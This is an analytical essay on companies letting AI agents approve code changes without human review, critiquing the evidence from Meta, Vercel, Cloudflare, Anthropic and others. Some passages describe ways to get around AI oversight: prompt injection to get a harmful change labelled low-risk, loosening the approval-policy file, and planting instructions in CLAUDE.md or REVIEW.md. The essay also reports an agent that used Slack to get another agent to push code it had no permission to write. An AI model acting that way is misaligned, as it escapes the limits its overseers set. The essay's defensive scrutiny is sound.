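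The researchers estimated the effect on speed with a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another over the same period. The estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The paper does not give the full model, so readers cannot check how well this assumption holds.

### Why the low incident rate is weak evidence for the review

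RADAR-reviewed diffs had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the incident rate. Meta found both differences statistically significant. However, RADAR is designed to select the safest diffs, so they should cause fewer failures even if its review adds nothing.

The paper's own description of the risk score shows how large this selection effect can be. It gives the example of flagging 10 percent of diffs and catching 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent of diffs then cause only 40 percent of the incidents. Their incident rate, relative to the average for all diffs, is:

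0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44

The unflagged diffs would therefore have less than half the average incident rate before RADAR's reviewer read any of them. The same calculation works for the results Abreu and colleagues measured.

| Share of diffs flagged | Share of incidents caught | Incident rate of unflagged diffs (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 42.3% | 0.64 |
| 10% (example in the RADAR paper) | 60% | 0.44 |
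| 50% | 88.5% | 0.23 |

Meta compares RADAR's diffs with all other diffs, which widens the gap. If RADAR handled the entire safer half in the last row, the other diffs would have 1.77 times the average incident rate, and RADAR's rate would be about one eighth of theirs. If RADAR handled only a small part of the safer half, the other diffs would be close to average, and RADAR's rate would be about one quarter of theirs.

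One fiftieth is still much lower. The AI reviewer may account for some of the remaining difference, but RADAR also selects diffs in other ways. It favours runbooks without recent incidents and edits that don't change the program's behaviour, and it usually admits only the safest 5 percent of human-written diffs. Meta has not published the incident rate of diffs that pass all these filters but still go through human review, so selection alone could explain the whole difference.

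The gap in reverts is smaller, perhaps because Meta trained the score to predict incidents. Engineers also revert diffs for milder problems or as a precaution, and the score may be worse at predicting those reverts.

Mockus and colleagues encountered the same kind of bias in reverse. In their data, diffs with more reviewers and better-tested files were more likely to cause incidents. Engineers recognise risky code and examine it more closely, so Mockus and colleagues did not conclude that reviews and tests were harmful. In the RADAR data, the diffs without human review are the safe ones, which makes skipping review look beneficial. The same bias affects any failure count among changes that a company has selected for automation, including Vercel's report of zero reverts.

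The paper is also somewhat unclear about how Meta calculated the rates. It gives reverts and incidents "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", but RADAR landed only 62 percent of those. If Meta counted reverts and incidents only from landed diffs but divided by all reviewed diffs, both rates would be too low by a factor of about 1.6. The true incident rate would then be closer to one thirtieth of the rate for other diffs, and the true revert rate a little over half.

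Meta made one attempt to find out what human reviewers would have added. According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. The footnote's wording is ambiguous, and the paper doesn't explain how the experts decided. Their conclusion is plausible, since the Google developers in Sadowski and colleagues' study rarely said that review comments had found a bug. But it rests on the opinion of Meta's own experts, who judged the incidents after they had happened.

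### The case for RADAR from its absolute incident rate

The incident rate also supports RADAR even without a comparison to other diffs. If diffs that skip review almost never cause incidents, reviewing them could prevent very few, regardless of why they are safe.

Meta does not publish the absolute rate, but older data allow a rough estimate. Abreu and colleagues' test had about one incident per 590 diffs. If that rate still applied to diffs outside RADAR, one fiftieth of it would be about one incident per 30,000 diffs. At the illustrative cost of 40 dollars per review used earlier, reviewing 30,000 diffs would cost 1.2 million dollars. Even if reviewers prevented every incident, human review would save money only if an average incident cost more than that.

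This is a better argument for RADAR than the comparison with other diffs, but it has limits. The 590 figure comes from one organisation within Meta in 2023, and a company of Meta's size may well have incidents that cost more than 1.2 million dollars. The calculation covers only failures that Meta recorded as incidents and traced to a particular diff. The researchers note that engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that the cause can be hard to identify when several diffs land close together.

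The estimate also omits other benefits of review, such as shared knowledge of the code. The paper mentions, without giving figures, a network analysis that found this loss currently acceptable because RADAR's diffs differ from those people usually review. The researchers expect that this may change as RADAR covers more diffs.

### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether RADAR can safely replace human reviewers, Meta would need to compare similar diffs. It could take the diffs that RADAR would approve, let a random half land without review, and send the rest to human reviewers. Random assignment should make the two groups equally risky at the start. Meta would count the incidents and reverts in each group, including those from diffs that reviewers had asked the authors to change.

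Meta has already run a similar experiment on its riskiest diffs. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a five-week trial on 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5 percent. Meta randomly assigned about half to a process that added a recommended reviewer and warned authors who tried to land the diff without approval. Authors in that group abandoned 13 percent more diffs, and the number of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by almost 10 percent. The time from publication to landing increased by only 0.45 percent. The trial did not measure incidents, but it shows that Meta can randomly assign diffs to different review processes.

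A trial of RADAR would need many more diffs because incidents are rare. If one diff in 30,000 caused an incident, Meta would need roughly 700,000 diffs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. That is more than RADAR had reviewed in total, and people would have to review half of the diffs in the trial. At a rate closer to one in 2,600, as in the safer half of Abreu and colleagues' test data, about 60,000 per group would be enough. Reverts are probably more common than incidents, so a trial that counted them could be smaller.

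Meta could also use data it already has to compare similar diffs with scores between the 25th and 50th percentiles from before and after it relaxed the threshold. Diffs in that range went to human reviewers before the change, and RADAR could land them afterwards. This comparison would remove much of the selection effect, although other changes at Meta during the same period could still distort the result.

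Deferred reviews, in which a colleague checks code that RADAR has already allowed to land, offer more direct evidence. If Meta recorded how often these reviews led to a fix or a revert, it could estimate how many faults human reviewers would have caught before landing. The paper reports no such figures.

Even the results of a well-designed trial would apply mainly to Meta, which has a large shared codebase, standard tools, extensive automated testing and staged releases. A company with weaker tests might see more failures at the same thresholds. Outsiders cannot check for such differences using the study's data, because Meta withheld the records of individual diffs and the exact dates for confidentiality and privacy reasons.

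## Vercel and other companies: an agent's approval in place of a colleague's

Meta could train its risk score on years of recorded incidents, which most companies don't have. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, instead has a general-purpose language model check each change against a written list of risky areas. If the model labels a change low-risk, an agent approves the pull request, which satisfies branch protection just as a colleague's approval would.

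Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe the system in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A monorepo is a single repository that holds several projects. Vercel's holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, dashboards and internal tools, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. All of them used to need a colleague's approval, and the average wait from "ready for review" to merge was 29 hours. Reviewers approved more than half without a comment, and 18 percent in under five minutes. Vercel concluded that these reviews caught very little, although a careful reviewer may also have no comments on a sound change.

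### How Vercel's classifier sorts changes

The risk classifier uses Google's Gemini model, which receives the changed lines, the title and the description. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high-risk and always need human review. Low-risk changes include visual edits, tests, documentation, reorganised code and features that are still switched off. The model has to quote lines from the change and explain its reasoning before it gives a label, so that the label depends on the code and not on the title. Two fixed rules override the model. Any change to 100 or more files is high-risk, and changes to files with code owners always require human review.

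Vercel tuned the classifier to err towards the high-risk label, because a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary review. It labels 93 percent of data integrity changes and 92 percent of security changes high-risk, compared with 0.2 percent of styling changes. About one security change in twelve is therefore labelled low-risk and can skip review unless it touches a code owner's files. The classifier also defaults to "low" when it finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines. It would probably treat the online shop's move from 20 to 30 search results as a visual edit, since the extra load on the database does not appear in the code.

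### The three phases of the rollout

In the first phase, a form of shadow mode, the model labelled every pull request, but the labels did not affect how the pull requests were handled. The team compared the labels with its own assessments and revised the prompt for about three weeks, until the classifier met the team's accuracy thresholds. Phamous and colleagues do not publish the thresholds or say whether the people judging the changes could see the model's labels. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the team's opinion about risk, and the team did not test whether the labels predicted failures.

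In the second phase, the agent posted its label and reasons on each pull request, and engineers could click a link marked "Incorrect?" to dispute them. The team reviewed these disputes and added the classifier's real mistakes to its test set. In the third phase, the agent's approval could replace a colleague's on low-risk changes, though authors could still ask a colleague for a review.

Vercel decided in advance to stop the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1 percent (three times the usual 1.7 percent), if engineers had to return the live service to an earlier version more than 7.2 times a week, or if the team turned against the system. The 5.1 percent limit was loose for low-risk changes, which engineers rarely revert anyway, but Vercel also set a 1 percent limit for changes that skipped review.

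### Faster merges and more attention to risky changes

Vercel reports that 58 percent of pull requests now merge without a human reviewer and that the average merge time has fallen to 10.9 hours. The 58 percent is hard to reconcile with Vercel's statement in the same post that colleagues still reviewed 43 percent of low-risk pull requests. That means 57 percent of low-risk pull requests skipped human review, and the share of all pull requests that did so must have been lower. The 58 percent may come from a later period or cover only low-risk changes.

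Each active author merged 3.8 pull requests a week, up from 2.6. A larger share of merges also happened in the evenings and on weekends, when fewer colleagues are likely to be around if something breaks.

Reviewers handled just over five pull requests a week instead of 13, and large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent. Vercel credits more thorough reviewing, but the agent also posts a warning on every high-risk change, which may prompt people to mention security. Hasty approvals of high-risk changes barely declined, from 12.4 to 11.9 percent. The only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the classifier had labelled high-risk and a person had then approved.

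### What zero reverts in 671 changes can prove

During the experiment, 671 low-risk changes skipped review and Vercel reverted none of them. The true revert rate could still be above zero, and the Wilson interval, a standard statistical method, gives an upper limit. It includes every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors. With zero reverts in n changes, the limit is the value of p at which

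p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For n = 671, this is 3.84 / 674.84, or about 0.57 percent, which Vercel rounds to 0.6. If the true rate were that high, the chance of no reverts in 671 changes would be only about 2 percent. The calculation assumes the changes fail independently and at the same rate.

At the repository's usual revert rate of 1.7 percent, Vercel would have expected about 11 reverts, but that rate includes high-risk changes. Low-risk changes that a colleague reviewed are a better comparison, and Vercel reverted 2 of 513 of these, or 0.39 percent. At that rate, 671 changes would produce 2.6 reverts on average and none about 7 percent of the time. The two groups may have the same revert rate, as Vercel says, but the data are too sparse to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Authors also chose which changes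 to send to a colleague, so the comparison has the same kind of selection bias as Meta's figures.

The result is good evidence that the revert rate for unreviewed low-risk changes is well below 1.7 percent. It can't show whether review prevents one failure in 500 changes, the break-even point in the earlier cost example. Vercel would need about 3,800 unreviewed changes without a revert just to bring the upper limit on the rate down to 0.1 percent.

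### Faults that a revert count misses

Some of Vercel's 671 changes could have been faulty even though none was reverted, because engineers often repair a fault with a new change and leave the old one in place. In *ReDef* (2025), a study of 22 software projects, reverts made up only about 13 percent of fix-related changes. If the same share applied at Vercel and five of the 671 changes later needed a repair, the chance that none of the five repairs was a revert would be 0.87⁵, or about 50 percent. Vercel may revert more readily than those projects did, which would lower that chance.

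Other faults take time to appear. *Agent responsibly* (Binshtok, 2026), which Vercel published a week before the results, gives the example of a database query that passes its tests but scans every row in production. The query might cause no trouble until the database grows. Security flaws can also stay hidden. In *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), engineers took a median of 250 days to revert faulty patches for warnings from code-checking tools. Vercel does not say how long it followed the 671 changes, but at over 400 pull requests a week, the experiment probably lasted only a few weeks.

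Reverts also provide little evidence about deliberate attacks. Vercel limits the damage from prompt injection by giving the model no tools and accepting only two labels from it. It also strips invisible characters from the input and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. According to Phamous and colleagues, the worst outcome of a successful attack is the automatic approval of one low-risk pull request. This understates the danger, because an attacker would be trying to get a harmful change labeled low-risk.

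### Ona's low-risk policy

Ona, which sells tools for running coding agents, also lets an agent approve changes but leaves the merge to a person. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, explains that engineers can't classify their own changes as low-risk, since this would tempt them to game the system. An automated check does it instead. A low-risk change must have fewer than 1,000 changed lines and must not touch any of the following:

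- protobuf files, which define the messages that programs exchange
- database migrations, which alter the structure of a database
- infrastructure or CI configuration
- authentication or authorisation logic
- audit logging or monitoring

The agent reviews the code of every pull request and can send even a qualifying change to a person if something looks wrong. This review matters because the criteria would admit a 900-line change to ordinary product code. Ona also treats a switch to another AI model as a material change to the policy, which needs approval from the head of product design and engineering.

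A person must merge the change, but no second person has to read it. Stark describes engineers who get the agent's approval within minutes and merge while they still have the work in mind, so the person who merges is often the author. Ona also relies on this manual merge for its audit trail.

Ona compared the four weeks before the first automatic approval, on 13 March 2026, with the four weeks after. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and merged pull requests rose from 1,316 to 4,149. The reported weekly deployments, which rose from 329 to 1,037, are the merged pull requests divided by four, so they add no independent evidence. At the same time, Ona stopped assigning reviewers automatically and made authors choose their own, so the agent may not have caused all of the improvement. Stark gives no figures for reverts or incidents, so the effect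 on safety is unknown.

### Cloudflare's AI reviewer

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network and sells security services, built an AI reviewer that can block changes as well as approve them. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), up to seven specialised agents check each merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) for problems in areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating model removes duplicate and doubtful findings, then decides. It approves clean code and usually approves code with a single warning. It withdraws any earlier approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and it blocks the merge if there is a critical finding.

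Cloudflare also sorts changes by risk, but it uses the result to decide how many agents to run, whereas Vercel uses it to decide whether a person has to review the change. At Cloudflare, a typo fix gets two agents, while any change to a security-sensitive file gets the full set.

A human reviewer can override the system by commenting "break glass". Reviewers did this in 288 of 48,095 merge requests (0.6 percent) between 10 March and 9 April 2026. The low number, which Cloudflare is proud of, is a poor measure of accuracy because an engineer may find it easier to satisfy a mistaken objection than to override it.

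The bot formally approves changes in GitLab, but its approval does not appear to replace a person's. Cloudflare calls the AI review an initial pass and says it "isn't a replacement for human code review", at least with current models. The agents struggle to judge whether a change fits the system's overall design, will break other systems, or contains subtle timing bugs. The company does not say whether the bot counts toward any required number of approvals, and it reports no merges without a human reviewer. The AI review therefore seems to work mainly as an extra check that can block code a colleague would have accepted.

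A later post by Reimann, *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, reports that the reviewer had flagged close to 230,000 violations of the company's written standards and withheld approval because of almost 16,000 of them. The post's introduction describes these as 16,000 blocked merges, but Reimann later explains that the reviewer either withholds approval or blocks the merge, depending on severity, so it is unclear how many changes it stopped.

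All three companies have a commercial interest in these accounts. Vercel sells automated code review, Ona's post ends by inviting readers to set up its review tool, and Cloudflare built its internal AI systems on products it sells. Each company also chose its own measures and reported its own results.

### Shadow mode at other companies

Rewind, which sells data backups, and Assembled, which sells customer support software, have less to gain from promoting AI review. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes Rewind's trial, and *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes Assembled's. The table compares how four companies tested their systems before relying on them more widely.

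| Company | Trial | What the team compared or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | About three weeks of prompt revisions, then visible labels | The model's labels and the team's own view of the risk |
| Ona | Two weeks of observation | Pull requests where the human reviewer added only an approval |
| Rewind | One week across more than 400 repositories | The bot's verdicts and reviewers' decisions, with a 90% agreement target |
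| Assembled | A small test group, length not given | The system's decisions and those of the team that owned the policy |

Assembled's trial went beyond shadow mode, because the system could already approve the test group's changes while the policy team checked every one.

At Rewind, reviewers agreed with about 99 percent of the bot's approvals, but reviewers approve most changes anyway. Reviewers at Vercel asked for corrections on only 0.9 percent of low-risk pull requests, or about 2 percent of those they reviewed if the 0.9 percent includes the unreviewed ones. A program that approved everything in such a queue would agree with the reviewers at least 98 percent of the time. A more demanding test would measure how often the bot rejects changes that reviewers also rejected.

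Rewind also ran a simulated version of its reviewer on roughly 3,000 past pull requests before building the real system. Testing on past changes has an advantage over a live trial because a team can include changes that later caused incidents. North reports no reverts or incidents linked to the bot's approvals in live use, but stresses that the sample is small. About 40 percent of pull requests qualified, many of them routine version updates of Rewind's own libraries, so the share may fall as the system covers more varied code.

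Intercom, another customer support software company, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that a pilot of just over 100 pull requests produced no reverts. By the formula above, 100 changes without a revert would put the upper limit on the revert rate at 3.7 percent, more than twice Vercel's usual rate. Intercom also found that engineers reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written backend changes and 5.39 percent of human-written ones, but that comparison concerns who wrote the code, so it can't show whether AI approval is as safe as human approval. People had approved every product change behind Intercom's past outages, but that can't show it either if every change needed a person's approval at the time.

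Teams that use Copilot can run a similar trial without building anything, by leaving its approvals switched off and comparing GitHub's assessments with their colleagues' decisions.

Shadow mode can't show how authors will behave once the approvals count. At Assembled, where automatic approvals grew to 43 percent of merges, engineers added better descriptions and test evidence, and split large changes into smaller ones that were more likely to qualify. Smaller changes are easier to check, but a major redesign could pass in pieces without anyone reviewing the whole. Wang's team tracks approval rates for each engineer and talks to the heaviest users, partly to learn whether they have found ways to game the policy. Reverts held steady at 0.8 percent of pull requests, but Wang cautions that the period was too short to be conclusive because people often report bugs late.

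## Anthropic: approval by risk tier and the Claude Ship product

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, no longer requires a person's approval for some of its own code changes. In November 2026 it also began selling an agent that can approve changes at other companies. The best-documented part of Anthropic's own practice is that of the team that builds Claude Code, its coding agent. Wang (2026) describes the team's process in *How the Claude Code team does code review* and puts Claude's share of the code at about 90 percent.

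Anthropic uses this process because of the volume of changes. The number merged per day in its monorepo rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At roughly 40 minutes per review, the estimate derived earlier from Google's data, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 20,000 hours a day, or 2,500 people working full time. Claude Code has a separate repository, but the team describes similar pressure there.

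The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, so the team does not aim to have a colleague read most changes. It tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request receives and how long it waits for a person. It also tracks revert and incident rates, because faster review doesn't help if engineers spend the saved time on repairs.

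### From the author's machine to the pull request

Most of the checking now happens before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, a program that looks for common mistakes in code. A second agent then reads the change without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. In *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the post, @IT adds an estimate by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, that letting Claude verify its own work makes the result two to three times better.

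Once the pull request is open, the CI checks run, and any failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents also search for bugs in parallel, comparing the change with its stated purpose and with the rest of the repository. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts only the findings that enough agents accept. Every posted finding blocks the merge until the author fixes it or closes the discussion with a reason. A separate security review can block the merge in the same way.

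Voting filters out false alarms, but it can also filter out subtle bugs. Suppose at least two of three agents must accept a finding, and each judges independently. If each agent has a 90 percent chance of recognising an obvious bug, the finding passes 97 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance of recognising a subtle bug, the finding passes 35 percent of the time, less often than if one agent decided alone.

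The published figures are consistent with the reviewer raising few false alarms. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced a version for customers in March 2026, reports that engineers marked less than 1 percent of findings as incorrect. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16 to 54 percent. In one case the reviewer flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service.

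These numbers do not measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. To find out, the team collected pull requests that had caused incidents or needed reverting, and engineers who knew the code confirmed where each bug was. The AI reviewer runs on this collection every day, and the team scores it again after each change to the prompt, the tools or the model. This is a harder test than Rewind's comparison with reviewers' decisions, because every bug in the collection got past earlier checks. It still leaves out bugs that nobody has found, and if the team keeps tuning against the same examples, the reviewer's score may improve more than its ability to find bugs in new code.

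Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gives one figure of this kind, for a different product. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* estimates that the company's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai, its chat service. That is useful, but about two-thirds would still have got through. The review agents can also consult records of past incidents, and Clinton doesn't say whether the estimate excluded the records of these incidents.

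### After approval

An approved change enters a merge queue, which repeats all the checks on the latest version of the shared code with the change applied. This catches pull requests that work separately but not together, for example when one renames a function and another adds a call to the old name.

New behaviour usually sits behind a flag, which lets the team turn a feature on or off without releasing new software. Anthropic's employees get the feature first. Public releases then go to a "latest" channel and later to a "stable" one. The author of the change and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag, revert the change or release a fix.

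The team argues for so many layers because each catches some of what the others miss. If four layers each independently missed 30 percent of faults, only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent, would pass them all. But some faults are hard for every layer to catch. In spring 2026, Claude Code had a bug in how it cached the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's post-mortem, quoted by the cloud vendor Tenki, the bug had passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of automated tests and a period of internal use.

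### Three risk tiers

How many people have to approve a pull request depends on a risk classifier, which reads the change and assigns it to a tier.

| Risk tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes; sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt | One |
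| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two approvals | Two |

A second classifier can call in another person even when the tier doesn't require one, and changes to certain paths always need human approval. A risky change that the first classifier labels low-risk therefore skips human approval only if the second classifier also misses the risk and no path rule applies.

The online shop's move from 20 to 30 search results would probably count as an ordinary product change at Anthropic and need one approval, whereas Vercel's classifier would probably have let it through as a visual edit. But if the shop's developer put the new page length behind a flag, it might qualify as low-risk at Anthropic too. That makes some sense, because the team could switch the change off within minutes. A flag offers less protection if the change also corrupts stored data, or if the fault is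 in code that runs whether the flag is on or off.

The medium tier contains some surprisingly delicate code, including the system prompt and the automatic updater. The model receives the system prompt's instructions in every session, so a bad edit can affect all users at once. A fault in the updater could stop users from receiving the fix, which would weaken the rollback that the whole process relies on. One approval may not be enough for such changes, although several human reviewers also missed the caching bug.

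### What the revert figures can show

According to Wang, merged pull requests in the Claude Code repository more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked these figures. Even if the figures are accurate, they cannot isolate the effect of removing human approvals, because they cover all pull requests together and other things changed over the same months.

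The mix of changes is one example. The figures below are invented, with 4 percent of riskier changes and 0.2 percent of routine ones needing reverting in both months.

| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier changes | 500 merged, 20 reverted | 500 merged, 20 reverted |
| Routine changes | 500 merged, 1 reverted | 1,500 merged, 3 reverted |
| All changes | 1,000 merged, 21 reverted (2.1%) | 2,000 merged, 23 reverted (1.15%) |

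Merges double and the reverted share falls by 45 percent, although neither kind of change has become safer and total reverts have risen. Agents make small routine changes easy to produce, so a shift of this kind is quite likely.

The AI reviewer, the instructions that guide Claude's coding and the models may also have improved during those months. If so, reverts might have fallen even further with human approvals still in place. As at Vercel, the revert count can leave out faults that the team fixed in other ways, such as by turning off a flag. The post appeared on 15 October, only two to six weeks after the September changes were merged, so some of their faults may not have appeared yet.

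Given these figures, the new process is unlikely to have caused a large rise in obvious breakage. We would need a randomised trial like the one outlined for RADAR to learn what the missing approvals would have caught.

### Fifty rounds of review in one night

The team also describes a failure that would be very unlikely with human reviewers. A pull request that an agent had written for an internal command-line tool went through more than fifty rounds of review and repair overnight. A person would have ignored the trivial comments or stopped for the night, but an agent tends to act on every comment. Each repair then triggers another review, which can produce more comments.

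The team traced the history of the lines that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59 percent had been there since the first review. In most cases, then, the reviewer was finding a few more old problems each time rather than new mistakes introduced by the repairs. A thorough first review could have reported these old problems together. At the average price of $15 to $25 per review that Anthropic quoted to customers in March, fifty rounds would cost $750 to $1,250.

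The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. According to @IT, the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65 to 78 percent. The share needing five or more rounds fell from 8.9 to 1.5 percent, and the average number of reviews fell from 2.08 to 1.32. These numbers would also improve if the reviewer reported fewer real bugs, so the team also tracks recall, the share of known bugs that the reviewer finds. Without recall figures from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell whether the faster reviews missed more bugs.

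### The missing circuit breaker

The team still lacks a circuit breaker, an automatic control that would require more human approvals whenever reverts or incidents rise. For now, someone has to notice the rise on a dashboard and respond. The engineers want to have the circuit breaker before they let more changes merge without human approval.

Such a control is hard to build because bad merges are rare and often discovered late. Suppose 1 percent of changes normally need reverting and the circuit breaker checks each batch of 500. A normal batch would contain five reverts on average. If the breaker tripped at ten, it would trip by chance in about 3 percent of normal batches. If the true revert rate doubled, it would still fail to trip in nearly half of batches. Larger batches would make it more accurate, but more bad changes would merge before it tripped.

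### Who understands the code

Code review also spreads knowledge of the code. The team takes a more controversial position here: nobody on it has a complete mental model of Claude Code, and it believes nobody needs one. An engineer who wants to understand part of the product asks Claude, which can explain the current code in a few minutes.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that practitioners are testing this claim. Developers who work with agents already ranged from those who read every line to those who, like Steinberger, read little.

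The claim is unremarkable when applied to any single person, since large codebases were too big for one person to remember long before agents wrote them. It matters more whether somebody understands each part well enough to notice when a change to it is wrong. Explanations on request help engineers who already suspect a problem more than those who don't know what to ask, and they may not reveal why a colleague chose one design over another if nobody wrote the reason down.

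This gap could weaken the tiers that still depend on people. Engineers learn the files partly by reading routine changes, so the two people who approve a high-risk change may gradually get worse at judging such changes if they no longer see routine ones.

According to O'Reilly, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, started on a problem a user had reported, but it was already fixed. A colleague had scheduled Claude to look for feedback that had gone unanswered for 24 hours and open pull requests to address it. Wu learned of the fix when her own Claude found the merged change. The agents had prevented duplicate work, but she hadn't known that part of her product had changed.

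The team tries to compensate by working in open channels, where anyone can see what others are building, and by following a rule it calls "You land it, you own it", under which whoever merges a small or medium change normally repairs it if it breaks. The rule settles who has to respond, but an owner who never read the code may still need Claude to explain what went wrong.

### Automated security review of project designs

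Anthropic has also automated an approval step that comes before teams write any code. Teams used to submit a project's design to the security team for a project security review, meant to catch flaws before months of development. According to Clinton, the security team built a web application in which Claude reads the design document, compares it with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and points out possible weaknesses and remedies. The company later connected the application to an internal index of policies, past decisions and related systems so that Claude could find facts missing from the document.

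At first this only saved the security specialists time. Once they trusted Claude's assessments, they let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the launch's risk low enough. For these launches, Claude's rating is the only independent judgement at this step. Clinton gives no error rate for the ratings and no threshold for "low enough".

His main argument is that prototypes now take hours, so a design flaw found late is easier to correct. This is convincing for wasted development work but weaker for a flaw that exposes customers' data, because the harm then depends on how long the flaw stays in the live product, not on how quickly somebody can rewrite it.

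Other controls offer some protection against bad approvals. Anthropic logs every automated approval with its reasons, and people check a sample weighted towards risky cases. Some codebases still require strict human approval. New AI reviewers start in shadow mode, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them.

One incident at Anthropic shows why human approval can still matter. An agent that investigates failures may read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but not change code. After a model upgrade, it used Slack to ask another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human reviewer stopped the change. Clinton concluded that an agent's permissions must account for which other agents it can reach. In a repository with a no-approval tier, a person would see a similar fix only if a classifier or path rule required human approval.

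### From "a human call" to Claude Approvals

When Anthropic launched Code Review for customers in March 2026, it said the tool would not approve pull requests because approval was "still a human call". In August it made auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts, the default for many Claude Code users, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). On 23 November it launched Claude Ship, a set of three agents for GitHub repositories, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to help AI agents review, fix and approve*. The set includes Code Review, which still doesn't approve pull requests, and another agent that does.

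| Agent | Status at launch | What it does | Can it approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Review | Generally available | Looks for bugs and posts its findings | No |
| PR Steward | Beta | Repairs failed checks, merge conflicts and problems raised in reviews | No |
| Claude Approvals | Beta | Applies the team's approval policy | Yes, where the policy allows it |

PR Steward comments after each push on what it changed and how to undo it. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes how the parts worked together on a correction to Anthropic's documentation. A product manager asked Claude about the error, and Claude opened a pull request. Code Review raised nothing serious enough to stop the merge. A documentation reviewer also agreed to the correction and Claude Approvals cleared it, so it went in that evening.

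Anthropic advises customers to start cautiously. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes its warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". But customers can now let changes merge without human approval, about six weeks after the Claude Code team said it wanted a circuit breaker before merging more of its own changes this way.

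### How a policy removes the last human action

The policy is a text file, `.claude/approvals.yml`, stored in the repository. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that each rule specifies the files it covers, how many people must approve changes to them, and whether Claude may approve. A rule can also depend on attributes of the pull request, such as its size or author, or on a classifier's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

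Under the policy, each required person is a "seat", and the author can fill one. A rule with two seats therefore requires the author and one colleague, and a rule with one seat requires only the author. If a rule has no seats, a change written by a bot can merge without a person looking at it.

Suppose the online shop sets its help pages to zero seats and lets Claude approve changes to them. GitHub's branch protection requires one approval, and auto-merge is on. A scheduled agent finds a misspelt word and opens a pull request. Claude submits an approving review, which GitHub counts as the required approval. Auto-merge then adds the change once the CI checks pass, with no human action since the system was set up.

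Claude can approve a change that nothing has examined for bugs, because a rule that allows Claude to approve does not start a Code Review by itself. To prevent this, the team has to require a passed Code Review for approval. Policy rules also cannot read CI results, so the team has to require its tests separately in GitHub.

### Side effects of observe-only mode

In observe-only mode, Claude Approvals posts the decision it would have made but does not approve anything. This is Anthropic's version of shadow mode, and it has the same limits as the trials at other companies.

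Observe mode can also change the review process. ryanvale (2026), in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, points out that adding a policy file can stop automatic Code Reviews, normally when the policy covers every file in a pull request and the matching rules do not mention Code Review. A team that thinks it has only added an observer may therefore lose an existing check. The Claude Approvals check also usually ends as "neutral" in this mode, which GitHub treats as passing, so an engineer could mistake the result for a successful review.

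### Who may change the policy file

Anyone who can merge a policy file into the repository's default branch, the main shared version of the code, can turn Claude Approvals on and use that file to decide which changes need a person. An owner of the company's Claude account can turn it off for the whole organisation.

Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so a pull request that loosens the rules affects only reviews that happen after it merges. If the existing rules let Claude approve changes to the policy file, an attacker could first submit a small edit that reduces the seats for payment code to zero, then submit the harmful change under the new rule.

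Other files affect the process less visibly. `CLAUDE.md` contains instructions for Claude's work on a project, and `REVIEW.md` lists what the AI reviewer should look for. Adding an instruction to ignore a certain kind of warning could weaken every later review. In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) supports the idea of the product but objects that its permissive starter policy doesn't protect the files that steer a team's agents.

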